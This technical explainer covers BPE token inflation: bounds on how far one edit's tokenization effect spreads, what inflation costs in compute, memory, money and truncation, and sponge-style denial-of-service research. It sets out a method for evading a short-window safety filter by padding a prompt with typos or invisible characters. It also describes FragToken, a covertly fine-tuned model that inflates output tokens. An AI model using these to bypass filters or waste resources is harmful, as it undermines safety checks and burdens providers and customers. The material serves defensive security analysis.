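Most edits stay far below these limits. A text would reach the upper limit only if no merge rule applied anywhere in it. That limit depends on the text that reaches the merge rules, so if a tokenizer first converts each "é" to a letter and an accent, the extra byte counts.

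### Which words split most

Changing one character can undo many merges in a long, common word. If the word is a single token, it has one merge fewer than it has bytes, which is the most possible for its length. A rare word of the same length is already split into several tokens, so it has fewer merges to lose.

Under the toy rules, the four words "lower", "low", "newer" and "lowest" take ten tokens in total. The table shows the effect of replacing one letter with "q".

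| Word | Tokens before | Average number added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| low | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| newer | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| lowest | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |

"Lower" and "newer" are equally long, but a typo can undo only one merge in "newer". In "lowest", the last three letters are already separate tokens, so a typo there doesn't change the token count.

The same holds for whole languages. *TokSuite* reports the average number of tokens per word for each of its tokenizers on the same translated sentences. Since ByT5's tokens are bytes, its figures give the bytes per word. English words have 4.40 bytes on average and take 1.30 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, so edits that add no bytes can inflate them at most 4.40 / 1.30 = 3.4 times. The same division for the other languages gives these ceilings:

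| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Turkish | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Farsi | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The English figures are lower than the 4.43 for running text, probably because the word counts leave out the spaces. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from English text, and its tokenizer already uses 4.91 tokens for an average Farsi word of 7.72 bytes, so edits can't split the word much further. Llama 3.2's tokenizer uses only 1.94, so Farsi takes much less computation to process, but an adversary has more room to add tokens.

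Better compression thus raises the limit on how much edits can inflate a text's token count. On *TokSuite*'s training text in five languages, GPT-2's tokenizer averages 2.6 bytes per token and Gemma 2's averages 4.7. An adversary who can only make typos could inflate the count by a larger factor with Gemma 2's tokenizer, though the edited text may still take fewer tokens than it would with GPT-2's.

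### Random edits and the worst edit

Most random typos miss the most damaging positions. Of the 19 letters in the four toy words, only the "l" and "o" of "lower" add three tokens when replaced. One random replacement adds 1.26 tokens on average, which gives a ratio of 1.13, compared with 1.30 for the best choice. With two replacements, the ratio is about 1.24 for random choice and 1.50 for the best choice.

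If a pre-tokenizer cuts the text at spaces, as in "the movie was miserable", the adversary can search each word separately. A five-letter word has about 290 candidates if the adversary may replace, delete, insert or swap lowercase letters. With a budget of k edits and at most one edit per word, the adversary's best choice is to edit the k words whose token counts can increase the most, because the total token count is the sum of the words' counts. The search takes longer if an edit can change tokens outside its own word.

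Edits also change the tokens more when they are spread out. Tao and colleagues corrupted a fixed share of the characters in a text and varied how many neighbouring characters were corrupted together. Corrupting single scattered characters gave a normalised token edit distance of 0.73, while corrupting runs of twelve gave 0.36. Once a typo has broken a word, further typos in that word have fewer merges left to block.

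No published work appears to measure how many more tokens the worst edit adds than random edits do. The closest studies search for edits that make a model give wrong answers. *Robust Encodings* compares an exhaustive worst-case search with a beam search, which changes one word at a time and keeps the five most promising versions. As part of a training method, Cohen and colleagues pick one type of edit at random, apply it at each position in a sentence, and use the model's gradients to estimate which version would most increase its error. Both procedures could search for the highest token count if they used it as the score. Tao and colleagues measure token edit distances, but only for random edits.

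## How far the effect of one edit can spread

In the misspellings so far, only the tokens within one word changed, but the merge rules alone don't guarantee this. BPE applies the highest-ranked rule that matches anywhere in the text, and each merge changes which rules apply beside it. One wrong letter could therefore, in principle, start a chain of different merges that shifts token boundaries all the way to the end of a document. Changes to the left of the edit always stop spreading. Even when boundaries keep shifting to the right, the number of added tokens stays limited with most merge lists.

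### Tokens before the edit

The text to the left of an edit stays the same, and only what follows it changes. The same is true of the earlier text in a chat, where each new message is added at the end. *Component-Weighted Centroid Search for Exact Incremental BPE* (2026) points out that a chat program can't just tokenize the new message and add the result to the old tokens, because a merge may join the end of the old text to the start of the new.

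Berglund and van der Merwe proved in 2023 that, with m merge rules learned in the ordinary way, appending text changes at most the last m tokens of the old text. The highest-ranked rule can join the last old token to new text, but it can't join two old tokens because it would already have done so. Once the last token has changed, the next rule can affect the token before it, and so on, one token per rule.

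A list of four rules shows the extreme case: d + e, c + de, b + cde and a + bcde. Applied in turn, they merge "abcde" into one token. Deleting the "e" leaves "abcd", which takes four tokens because no rule applies to it.

For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, the theorem allows up to 50,000 tokens to change. Nidhögg computed the actual reach from GPT-2's merge list and found that appended text can change tokens only in the last 129 bytes of the existing text. The worst case is a string of 129 bytes followed by an "e", which sets off a chain of 67 rules. An edit in the middle of a document can likewise change tokens at most 129 bytes to its left.

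### Tokens after the edit

Berglund and van der Merwe left open how far the effect spreads in the other direction, when someone adds text on the left. They gave an example in which it never stops. The merge rules, in order of rank, are c + ab, ab + c and a + b. The text "abcabcabc" is split into the tokens "abc", "abc", "abc". Adding a "c" in front changes the tokens to "cab", "cab", "cab", "c", and every token changes in this way however many times "abc" repeats. In their random tests the effect often did stop, so they asked whether some simple property of a merge list determines whether it stops.

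In a preprint dated November 2026, Nidhögg, an independent researcher, answers the question of how far an edit's effect can spread. The answer depends on the fact that merges only remove token boundaries. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) calls each merge a "boundary elimination" and shows that if you cut a tokenization at a token boundary, what remains is still the correct tokenization of the remaining text. So the edit's effect ends at the first boundary after the edit that the original and edited texts share, and all tokens beyond it are the same in both.

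The origin ripple is the distance to that shared boundary when one letter is added to the front of a text. The origin radius of a merge list is the largest origin ripple over all texts and added letters, or infinity if the ripples have no upper limit. Nidhögg's other measure, the label distance, is the token edit distance between the two sequences.

The label distance (the token edit distance) is at most one more than the ripple, so a disturbance that stops soon changes few tokens. A long ripple can also change few tokens. With the single rule a + a, the ripple was as long as the text, but the label distance was 1. Label distance is the relevant measure for inflation because token boundaries can move without adding any tokens.

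### Rules that join a token to itself

A merge list satisfies the ordering condition if every rule that produces a token ranks above every rule that uses it. The toy list satisfies it because l + o comes before lo + w, and both lo + w and e + r come before low + er. An ordinary learning phase normally produces such lists, because it can't join tokens it hasn't created yet.

Under this condition, the tokenizer in effect goes through the list once from top to bottom, applying each rule from left to right as often as it can. If a rule u + v merges two different tokens, its matches can't overlap, because the v of one would have to be the u of the next. Wherever the two texts have the same tokens, the rule makes the same merges, and it moves the first shared boundary to the right by at most the length of one v. If a list contains only such rules, these moves add up to a finite total.

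A rule t + t has no such limit. As with a + a, an extra t in front of a long row of identical tokens makes each pair start one token earlier, so the old and new boundaries don't line up before the row ends.

Nidhögg proves that, under the ordering condition, the origin radius is infinite exactly when the list has a self-joining rule that can apply. Some self-joining rules never can, such as ba + ba in the list a + b, b + a, ba + ba. The top rule turns "baba" into "b", "ab", "a", so two "ba" tokens are never adjacent. With this list, an added letter affects at most the next two letters.

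Infinite radii are common. Nidhögg checked 484 small lists, each with one to three rules on two letters, and 370 had an infinite radius.

### A limit on the number of added tokens

Boundaries may shift without limit, but under the ordering condition the token edit distance can't grow without limit, however long the text is. If one character is inserted, deleted or replaced, then with m rules

d ≤ (m + 1)(m + 2) / 2

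The proof tracks the stretches in which the two token sequences differ. At first they differ in one stretch, one character long. Each rule can add one token of difference for every existing stretch, plus one more, and a self-joining rule can also create a new stretch. If every rule did both, the total difference after m rules would be 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1), which equals the bound.

Without self-joining rules there is only one stretch, and Nidhögg gives a much lower limit of 1 + 3m/2, rounded up, which is 7 for the four toy rules. In the earlier examples, the most damaging edit to "lower" was inserting a "q" to make "lqower", which gave a token edit distance of 5.

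The bound also limits inflation. The token count changes by the number of tokens inserted minus the number deleted, so one edit can't add more tokens than the token edit distance.

For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, however, the formula gives 1,250,075,001 tokens. A sharper version that accounts for the number of self-joining rules, 244 in GPT-2, gives about 12.3 million. Neither number is a practical guarantee, because a text can't have more tokens than bytes, so the byte count is already the stricter limit for any text under 12 megabytes.

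Nidhögg also computed the largest possible distance for very small lists by checking every ordered list on two letters, including 308,816 lists with five rules.

| Rules | Quadratic bound | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 21 | 11 |

The largest distance is 2m + 1 in each row, but this pattern does not hold for six or more rules. Nidhögg constructs lists whose distance grows roughly as m²/10, so no bound for all ordered lists can grow more slowly than m². Those lists are artificial, and the preprint gives no exact maximum for GPT-2's own list. That maximum could be far below 12.3 million.

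The proofs of the quadratic bound are long and appear in a single-author preprint. Nidhögg reports using large language models to help derive proofs and verifying each suggestion. The searches of small lists agree with the bound, but they can't confirm it for lists of 50,000 rules. The argument that self-joining rules shift boundaries without limit is short enough to check by hand.

### Merge lists that break the ordering condition

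Nidhögg gives a six-rule list for which the token edit distance has no limit:

1. a + a → aa
2. a + b → ab
3. a + ab → aab
4. b + aab → baab
5. aab + b → aabb
6. aa + b → aab

Rules 4 and 5 use "aab" but rank above rule 6, which produces it. The table traces the text "aabbaabb" and the same text with a "b" in front.

| Rule applied | "aabbaabb" | "baabbaabb" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, twice | aa, b, b, aa, b, b | b, aa, b, b, aa, b, b |
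| 6 | aab, b, aa, b, b | b, aab, b, aa, b, b |
| 5 on the left, 4 on the right | aabb, aa, b, b | baab, b, aa, b, b |
| 6 | aabb, aab, b | baab, b, aab, b |
| 5 on the left, 4 on the right | aabb, aabb | baab, baab, b |

In the original text, the first "aab" has no "b" before it, so rule 5 joins it to the "b" after it. Adding a "b" before it means rule 4 can apply too, and rule 4 ranks higher, so the "aab" is joined to the added "b" instead. This leaves the last "b" in the block unused, and rule 4 then joins that "b" to the "aab" in the next block.

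Suppose a text repeats "aabb" 1,000 times and has 1,000 tokens. A one-letter edit can turn it into 1,001 tokens, none of which appear in the original. The token edit distance is 1,001, because every token is replaced and one is added, but the inflation ratio is only 1.001.

Breaking the condition can also cause large inflation. Suppose the three-rule list of Berglund and van der Merwe gets a fourth rule, abc + abc. Then "abc" repeated 1,000 times takes 500 tokens, because the "abc" tokens join in pairs. With a "c" in front, the text takes 1,001 tokens, because no rule joins "cab" to "cab". The added letter doubles the token count, however long the text is. This can't happen with an ordered list, because its limit on added tokens doesn't grow with the text.

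### Merge lists in real models

Nidhögg examined four production vocabularies: GPT-2's, Llama 3's, and cl100k_base and o200k_base from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. The last column gives the sharper bound for the lists to which it applies.

| Vocabulary | Merge rules | Self-joining rules | First self-joining rule | Limit on tokens changed by one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 244 | 42nd, l + l | 12.3 million |
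| cl100k_base | 100,000 | 305 | 1st, space + space | 30.7 million |
| o200k_base | 199,742 | 513 | 1st, space + space | 102.7 million |
| Llama 3 | 127,066 | 454 | 1st, space + space | not covered |

All four vocabularies have an infinite origin radius. GPT-2's first 41 rules give a radius of at most 3, and the 42nd makes it infinite. In the other three vocabularies, the first rule alone makes it infinite. When Nidhögg added one space before a run of up to 64 spaces, every space in the original run was in a token with different boundaries.

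The table gives no limit for Llama 3 because its real tokenizer doesn't quite follow the ordering condition. Nidhögg derived an ordered list from the ranks of Llama 3's tokens, but this list splits 110 of the vocabulary's strings differently from the real merge procedure. In those cases, a merge can depend on a token that ranks below the merge's result. The infinite radius still holds because it follows from the first rule.

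Even when a list of merge rules has an infinite radius, some edits affect only nearby text. With the first 800 of GPT-2's merge rules, 30 of the 78 characters can have an unlimited effect when added to the front of a text, while the other 48 affect at most the next nine characters. Nidhögg also proves that a list has an infinite radius exactly when some endlessly repeating string has two tokenizations whose boundaries never coincide. Ordinary prose rarely repeats itself like that, so its token boundaries probably coincide again soon after an edit, but the preprint doesn't measure this on real text.

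### How the pre-tokenizer contains the effect

All these results for production vocabularies treat the text as one unbroken string. Nidhögg leaves the pre-tokenizer out of its model, but in practice the pre-tokenizer is the main thing that limits how far the effect of an edit spreads.

GPT-2's pre-tokenizer cuts text into runs of letters, runs of digits and runs of other symbols, each with at most one space in front. Contractions such as "'s" and runs of whitespace form separate pieces. No token crosses a cut, so in "the movie was miserable" a typo in "movie" can't change the tokens of "miserable", whatever the merge list contains. The piece " movie" is six bytes long, including the space, so replacing one plain letter with another can add at most five tokens, a far more useful limit than 12.3 million.

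Some edits also change where the pre-tokenizer splits the text. Deleting a space joins two words into one piece, and inserting a digit into a word divides it. The effect then normally reaches only the pieces next to the edit.

This protection depends on the pieces being short, and a pre-tokenizer like GPT-2's sets no maximum length. A long run of spaces, as in indented code or padded tables, is a single piece, and so is a row of "=" signs or one letter repeated thousands of times. Text without spaces, such as Chinese, minified code or a DNA sequence, can also form long pieces, although a pre-tokenizer that cuts at punctuation as well as spaces will keep most pieces of code short.

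A shift in token boundaries can add few tokens, even in a long piece. Suppose the merge rules are a + a, aa + aa and aaaa + aaaa, so the longest token has eight letters. A row of 8,000 "a"s takes 1,000 tokens. If someone inserts a "b" after the third letter, the row becomes "aa", "a", "b", then 999 eight-letter tokens, then "aaaa", "a". The boundaries have shifted across nearly all 8,000 letters, but the count has risen only to 1,004.

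The designers of a tokenizer may also want tokens to cross spaces. Berglund and van der Merwe mention the database command "LEFT OUTER JOIN", which expresses one idea and would ideally be one token. If a tokenizer allows this, spaces no longer always stop the effect of an edit from spreading. They also warn that a system that relies on pieces being short may be open to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads it with text.

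The pre-tokenizer can itself spread the effect of an edit. Some pre-tokenizers divide numbers into groups of up to three digits. If the grouping starts from the left, "1234567" becomes "123", "456", "7", and putting a 9 in front gives "912", "345", "67". Every group changes, but there are still three. In a longer number, the shift would continue to the last digit and add at most one group.

The search for special-token strings and Unicode normalization can also carry an effect past the usual cuts. Special-token strings are fixed strings that the tokenizer handles before any merging, and dividing a prompt inside one could change which strings the search finds. Unicode normalization converts characters to a standard form. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), a method for tokenizing long prompts in parallel segments, has to avoid both effects when it chooses where to divide a prompt. For tokenizers that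 normalize text, it looks for a safe point within 256 characters on each side of a proposed division, and doesn't divide there unless it finds both points.

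## What longer sequences cost in compute, money and lost text

Some consequences of token inflation depend only on how many tokens a text has. A longer sequence takes more computation and memory, costs someone more money, and may lose its end if it no longer fits in the context window.

### Computation

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Inside a layer, each token is a list of d numbers, and d is the model's width. For a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one layer needs about

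24nd² + 4n²d

additions and multiplications to process n tokens.

The first term is the work the layer does on each token separately. The layer multiplies the token's list by four d × d tables and two d × 4d tables, which hold 12d² numbers in all. Each number requires one multiplication and one addition, so this work takes 24d² operations per token. The second term is attention, the step in which the layer compares every token with every other. Comparing each of the n² pairs takes about 2d operations, and using the result takes another 2d.

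Only the compute for attention grows with the square of the token count. The formula can be written as 4nd(6d + n), so its two terms are equal when n = 6d, which is 24,576 tokens for a model with d = 4,096.

| Tokens before | Attention's share of the work | Work after doubling the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 | 29% | 2.6 times |
| 24,576 | 50% | 3.0 times |
| 100,000 | 80% | 3.6 times |

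Doubling the number of tokens about doubles a transformer's compute for short prompts and roughly quadruples it for very long documents. People often describe this compute as "quadratic", which would mean a factor of 4 in every row and overstates the harm for short prompts.

The formula is approximate. In models that generate text, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so a program can halve the second term by skipping the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. Many recent models also restrict attention in some layers to nearby tokens. Others use only some of their large tables for each token, which shrinks the first term and makes attention a significant share of the compute at shorter input lengths.

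A few edits also have the least relative effect on long documents. One extra token adds about 8.5 times as much computation to a 100,000-token document as to a 1,000-token prompt, because attention compares it with many more tokens, but the document's total computation is far larger. The worst typo in "lower" adds three tokens, which increases computation by 0.3% for the short prompt and 0.005% for the long document. Doubling the long document's token count would take more than 33,000 such typos.

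### Memory

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which a model handles a request. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores some of the results. It then writes the answer one token at a time, running a full pass for each new token and reusing the stored results.

These stored results are the key-value cache. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a "key" for comparing the token with later ones and a "value" that later tokens can draw on. If each list has d two-byte numbers, a token takes up 4d bytes per layer. With d = 4,096 and 32 layers, that is about half a megabyte per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 0.5 GB and one of 100,000 needs 52 GB. Many newer models share keys and values between parts of the attention step and need only a fraction of this memory.

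The memory needed to cache a prompt grows in proportion to its number of tokens. An inflation ratio of 2 therefore doubles the cache, so the same hardware can serve fewer people at once.

A longer prompt also increases the compute needed to generate the answer, since every new token attends to the whole prompt. By the same formula, doubling a 1,000-token prompt adds about 4% to the compute for each answer token, while doubling a 100,000-token prompt adds 80%.

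### Sponge examples

The idea of attacking a model by making it use more energy or time is older than ChatGPT. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that maximize a neural network's energy use or running time. They kept the input size fixed (for text, the number of characters) and examined how much energy use and running time could still vary.

They proposed two reasons why it might. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network costs more. The other reason is the number of tokens. In their example, the 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" take four tokens:

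- "Athazagoraphobia" becomes "ath", "az", "agor", "aphobia".
- "Athazagoraphpbia", with one wrong letter, becomes "ath", "az", "agor", "aph", "p", "bi", "a".
- "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" becomes 16 tokens, one for each character.

The typo gives an inflation ratio of 1.75. The version with slashes gives 4, the highest ratio possible for this word without adding bytes, but any reader would notice the change.

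The researchers used the model's gradients to guide the search when they had its parameters. When they could only send it inputs, they used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the energy or response time for each, and evolves the pool to increase that measurement. The search doesn't start from a given text, so its results are not small edits of one.

The attack often increased language models' energy use and response time by a factor of 30. It worked on ordinary processors, graphics processors and a simulated custom chip. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000.

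Extra input tokens can explain only a small part of these increases. Edits can multiply the token count of ordinary English by at most about 4.4 with plain letters and about 18 with four-byte characters, and at such short lengths the computation grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens. The rest most plausibly comes from longer output. A translation model keeps generating tokens until it produces an end marker, and Shumailov and colleagues note that unknown words can lengthen both the input and the output. Their estimate of the computation multiplies the two lengths.

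So *Sponge Examples* is good evidence that a limit on characters doesn't limit cost. It doesn't measure what input inflation costs by itself.

### Whether BPE has made typos harmless

*ThinkTrap*, from December 2025, describes a more recent attack of this kind, which searches for short prompts that make commercial chatbots write extremely long answers. On a test server with 16 AI processors, five such requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower.

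The paper reviews earlier attacks that alter a few tokens of a prompt to make the answer longer. It claims that BPE has made these attacks much less effective by making language models more tolerant of typing errors.

The claim is about output length, and it is plausible because a model that understands a misspelled question has no particular reason to give a longer answer. But it doesn't cover input length, which misspellings can increase under BPE. BPE preserves the spelling of "lxwer", which a vocabulary of whole words would lose. Preserving it gives the model a chance to recognize the word but also adds three tokens to the input.

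There is also some evidence against the claim as it applies to outputs. In their work on FragToken, Wang and colleagues tested LLMEffiChecker, an earlier method that perturbs a prompt to prolong the answer, on models that use BPE. On 50 ordinary queries, the average answer grew from 326 tokens to 777, and generation took 2.1 times as long. The result doesn't separate typos from other perturbations, so it doesn't refute *ThinkTrap*, but it suggests that small changes to a prompt can still lengthen answers.

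*ThinkTrap* also claims that packing many tokens into the input doesn't work against models like those behind today's chatbots. These models lack the separate input-reading component of older translation models. If the claim is about computation, it is too strong, because the paper's own description of the two stages has computation and memory use rising with prompt length. It would be fairer to say that the attacker gains little, since input inflation multiplies the work by a small factor, while an answer that never ends can occupy a server until something stops it.

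### The same text in more tokens

FragToken (September 2026) trains a model to write ordinary answers in unusually short tokens. It doesn't edit text, but it is useful here because it increases the number of tokens while keeping the text readable and about the same length.

Wang and colleagues imagine a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular use. A dishonest contractor returns a model that uses more tokens for every answer. The company's running costs go up, even though the tokenizer is unchanged and users send their normal prompts.

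The next table compares FragToken with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Inflation is relative to the canonical tokenization of the same text. Accuracy is the average across tests of school maths, everyday physics and school science.

| Model | Inflation | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, FragToken | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, FragToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
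| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 2.23 | 81.8% | 81.6% | 78.9% | 74.7% |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy minor, which is true of the averages, but all four models lost between 3 and 5 percentage points in maths. OLMo-2's average rose only because its science score increased from 50.8% to 71.2%.

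Stronger inflation reduces accuracy more. When the researchers trained the Llama model to use the smallest tokens available, inflation reached 4.11, but the model's average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 72.4% and its maths accuracy from 84.5% to 58.0%. FragToken avoids most of this loss by keeping some common fragments whole.

On 50 queries, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were 10% shorter. If time had grown with the square of the token count, the model would have taken 6.6 times as long. Like the formula, this result suggests that compute grows close to linearly with token count for short texts.

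FragToken affects every request, whereas an attacker who sends prompts that need a lot of compute affects only their own. When attack requests made up a tenth of the traffic, FragToken multiplied total generation time by 2.56, and the most effective of the other attacks multiplied it by 1.88. Editing a prompt also lengthens only that prompt. If one prompt in ten has an inflation ratio of 2.3 and all are equally long to begin with, total input tokens rise by only 13%.

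Combining the two kinds of attack can lengthen the output further. Given a prompt that asked for a long answer, the original model produced 887 tokens and the altered model produced 2,020.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples in services that charged by the query, so the provider paid for an unusually expensive input. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dishonest providers, reports that billing by the token is now standard for commercial language models and that customers often cannot check the count. Under token billing, the customer pays for the extra tokens.

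The same text can have different prices. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen model to translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. Two of its answers were identical, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28 because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token answer costs 7.7% more.

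To find out how often identical answers differ in price, the researchers sent each of their prompts to several models 100 times. The prompts asked for translations, spelling corrections and rephrasings. In German, the version of an answer with the most tokens cost up to 15% more than the version of the same text with the fewest. The effect appeared in models from OpenAI and Anthropic and in open models, where it was much more regular. It was more common in languages with less training text. In Turkish and Swahili, one of OpenAI's models gave identical answers at different prices for at least 7% of the prompts.

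The differences may not average out in longer answers. Chatzi and colleagues found that once a model has split a word in an unusual way, it typically splits that word the same way again.

This price variation affects only what the model writes. The tokenizer always gives the same prompt the same tokens, so making a prompt more expensive takes an edit. Who pays for that edit depends on the arrangement:

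- If attackers send inflated prompts through their own account, they pay for the extra tokens themselves.
- If a company uses a model to process other people's text, such as emails or product reviews, the company pays and the attacker doesn't.
- If the service is free or has a flat monthly fee, the provider pays.

The second case is the most favourable to an attacker, but the sums can be small. Suppose a shop has a model read 10,000 emails a day, each 400 tokens long, at a made-up price of $3 per million tokens. That costs $12 a day, or $27.60 if every email has an inflation ratio of 2.3. Anyone able to send all those emails could raise the cost by simply making them longer, unless the shop limits the number of characters or someone would notice the padding.

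Charging by the character would remove price differences for identical text and make the provider bear the cost of token inflation. Chatzi and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to do this but doubt that providers would adopt it, because their profit would then vary from token to token.

### Truncation

Compute and price usually rise gradually as the number of tokens grows, but a context window has a hard limit. A text of 400 tokens fits in a model that reads at most 512. At an inflation ratio of 2.3, the same text has 920 tokens, so 408 of them don't fit. If the inflation is even throughout, the system cuts off the last 44% of the text.

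A text starts to lose tokens when its inflation ratio exceeds the window size divided by the text's original length. The next table shows what it takes to lose at least one token from a 512-token window. It assumes that each typo adds three tokens, as the most damaging one in "lower" does, and that each invisible character adds one.

| Original tokens | Ratio needed | Typos needed | Invisible characters needed |
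|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.13 | not possible | 413 |
| 250 | 2.05 | 88 | 263 |
| 400 | 1.28 | 38 | 113 |
| 500 | 1.03 | 5 | 13 |

Typos that only replace plain letters cannot reach the ratio in the first row, because their maximum is about 4.4. Five typos are enough to reach the ratio in the last row, and readers might disregard them.

The same ratios apply to larger windows, but longer texts need more edits, so it is easier to cut off the end of a short text in a small window. A document of 120,000 tokens in a window of 128,000 overflows at a ratio of only 1.07, but that takes 8,001 extra tokens, or 2,667 typos at three extra tokens each.

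Attackers can put 512 invisible characters before the first word instead of spreading their edits evenly. If each character takes one token, these fill the window and the whole text falls outside it, although the text looks unchanged on the screen.

Which text gets lost depends on the system. Many programs keep the beginning of a text and drop the end. A chat program may instead drop the oldest messages, including the user's first instructions. Some systems refuse a text that is too long, so an attacker can stop them from processing a text by lengthening it. Others split the text into parts and run the model on each, which avoids the loss but costs more.

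### A detector that reads 512 tokens

Detectors of machine-written text can be used to test what happens when a program with a fixed input limit receives heavily edited text. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) tested seven detectors that score at most the first 512 tokens of a text. They used RAID, a public collection of human and machine texts that includes eleven edited versions of each machine text in the study. One version replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and another inserts zero-width spaces between the characters.

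At 4.4 characters per token, 512 tokens hold about 2,250 characters of normal English. If a zero-width space separates each character from the next and takes one token, the same 512 tokens hold about 256 visible characters, or fewer than 50 words. If it takes three tokens, they hold only about 128 visible characters.

The detectors had mixed results on these texts. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that four of the detectors identified, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of human texts by mistake.

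| Detector | Unedited | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | 61% | 91% | 100% |
| Entropy | 35% | 88% | 100% |
| Entropy gap | 75% | 41% | 46% |
| Binoculars | 80% | 38% | 99% |

All four detectors use a language model's predictions. Log likelihood measures how probable each token is under the model, entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of the next token is, and the entropy gap compares these two measures. Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. The study's other three detectors, which rely partly or wholly on how highly the model ranks each token, also caught more of both kinds of edited text than of the unedited texts.

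A detector could reach these high detection rates just by reacting to strange characters, because the researchers set the thresholds on unedited human texts and all of RAID's edited texts are machine-written. For example, if every second token in a text is a zero-width space, half the tokens are very easy to predict, and a log-likelihood detector classifies easily predicted text as machine-written. It might also flag a human text with the same edits.

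Still, the results show that a detector can classify a text correctly even when much of it is cut off. Machine-written text normally keeps the same style throughout, so the beginning is often enough to identify it.

The limit also affects how Li, Chakraborty and Tewari measure the edits. They compute the token edit distance only on the part of each text that the detector scores. Edits after the limit count as no change, so their figures can understate how much of the whole document changed.

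### What this means for safety filters

A filter for harmful requests can't rely on a sample in the same way, because the only harmful sentence may be the last one. Suppose a filter reads the first 512 tokens of a text and passes the whole text to a chatbot that can read 100,000. The text is 400 tokens long, with a harmful request in the final 20. If an attacker adds 132 tokens before the request, the whole request falls outside what the filter reads, but the chatbot still receives it. The attacker can do this with 44 typos that add three tokens each, or 132 invisible characters that add one each.

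The attacker doesn't have to edit the harmful sentence, so the chatbot reads it in its normal tokens. Unlike an attack that makes a filter misread text within its window, this attack would work even against a filter that correctly judges everything it reads. It needs only a difference in size between the filter's window and the chatbot's.

Which edits work depends on the filter's tokenizer. With mBERT's tokenizer, for example, zero-width characters may add no tokens. An attacker who doesn't know which tokenizer the filter uses has to guess or try several kinds of edits.

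Padding the text with a hundred words of polite introduction would also push the request out of the window, unless the system limits the length of a text in characters. This requires no knowledge of tokenizers.

Such limits are easy to get wrong. A developer who assumes four characters per token might allow 2,000 characters for a 512-token filter. This works for ordinary English, which takes about 450 tokens at that length with Qwen3.8's tokenizer. But 2,000 plain characters can take up to 2,000 tokens, and 2,000 four-byte characters up to 8,000. Even without an attacker, text in some languages exceeds the window. With MiniCPM5-2B's tokenizer, 2,000 characters of Khmer take about 5,700 tokens.

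A limit of 512 bytes would always be safe with a byte-level tokenizer that doesn't first rewrite the text, since no token is shorter than a byte. But 512 bytes of English is fewer than 100 words and fills less than a quarter of the window, so there is good reason to count tokens instead.

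## What fragmented text does to a model's answers

Even when an edited text fits in the context window, the model may answer it wrongly. There are three possible explanations:

1. The sequence is longer, so the model has more tokens to deal with.
2. The tokens are unfamiliar in that combination. In training, the model met "lower" as one token and almost never as "l", "o", "w", "er".
3. The edit removed information. "Lxwer" no longer contains the "o", so the model has to guess the word.

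A typical typo does all three at once, so a drop in accuracy after typos doesn't show which one caused it. Other changes to the input do only one or two.

| Change to the input | Longer sequence | Unfamiliar tokens | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences added | yes | no | no |
| Same string, smaller tokens | yes | yes | no |
| Same string, same number of tokens, different boundaries | no | yes | no |
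| Zero-width spaces inserted | yes | yes | no |
| Typo that splits a word | yes | yes | yes |
| Typo that makes another common word | no | no | yes |

### The same string in different tokens

Re-encoding a text rules out the third explanation, because every character stays in place. *Broken Tokens?* tested re-encoding on three instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in answering questions and following instructions. It used 20 benchmarks, eleven with multiple-choice questions and nine with free-form answers, and encoded the questions in three ways: with the canonical tokenization, with a random tokenization drawn with equal probability from all those that split the canonical tokens further, and with one token per character.

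The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Score kept, random | Score kept, characters | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
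| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

The 93.4% in the paper's abstract is the best of these results. OLMo-2 lost more than a quarter of its score when the text was split into tokens at random, and nearly half its maths accuracy when it was split into single characters. Models with higher scores on normally tokenized text also kept a larger share of those scores.

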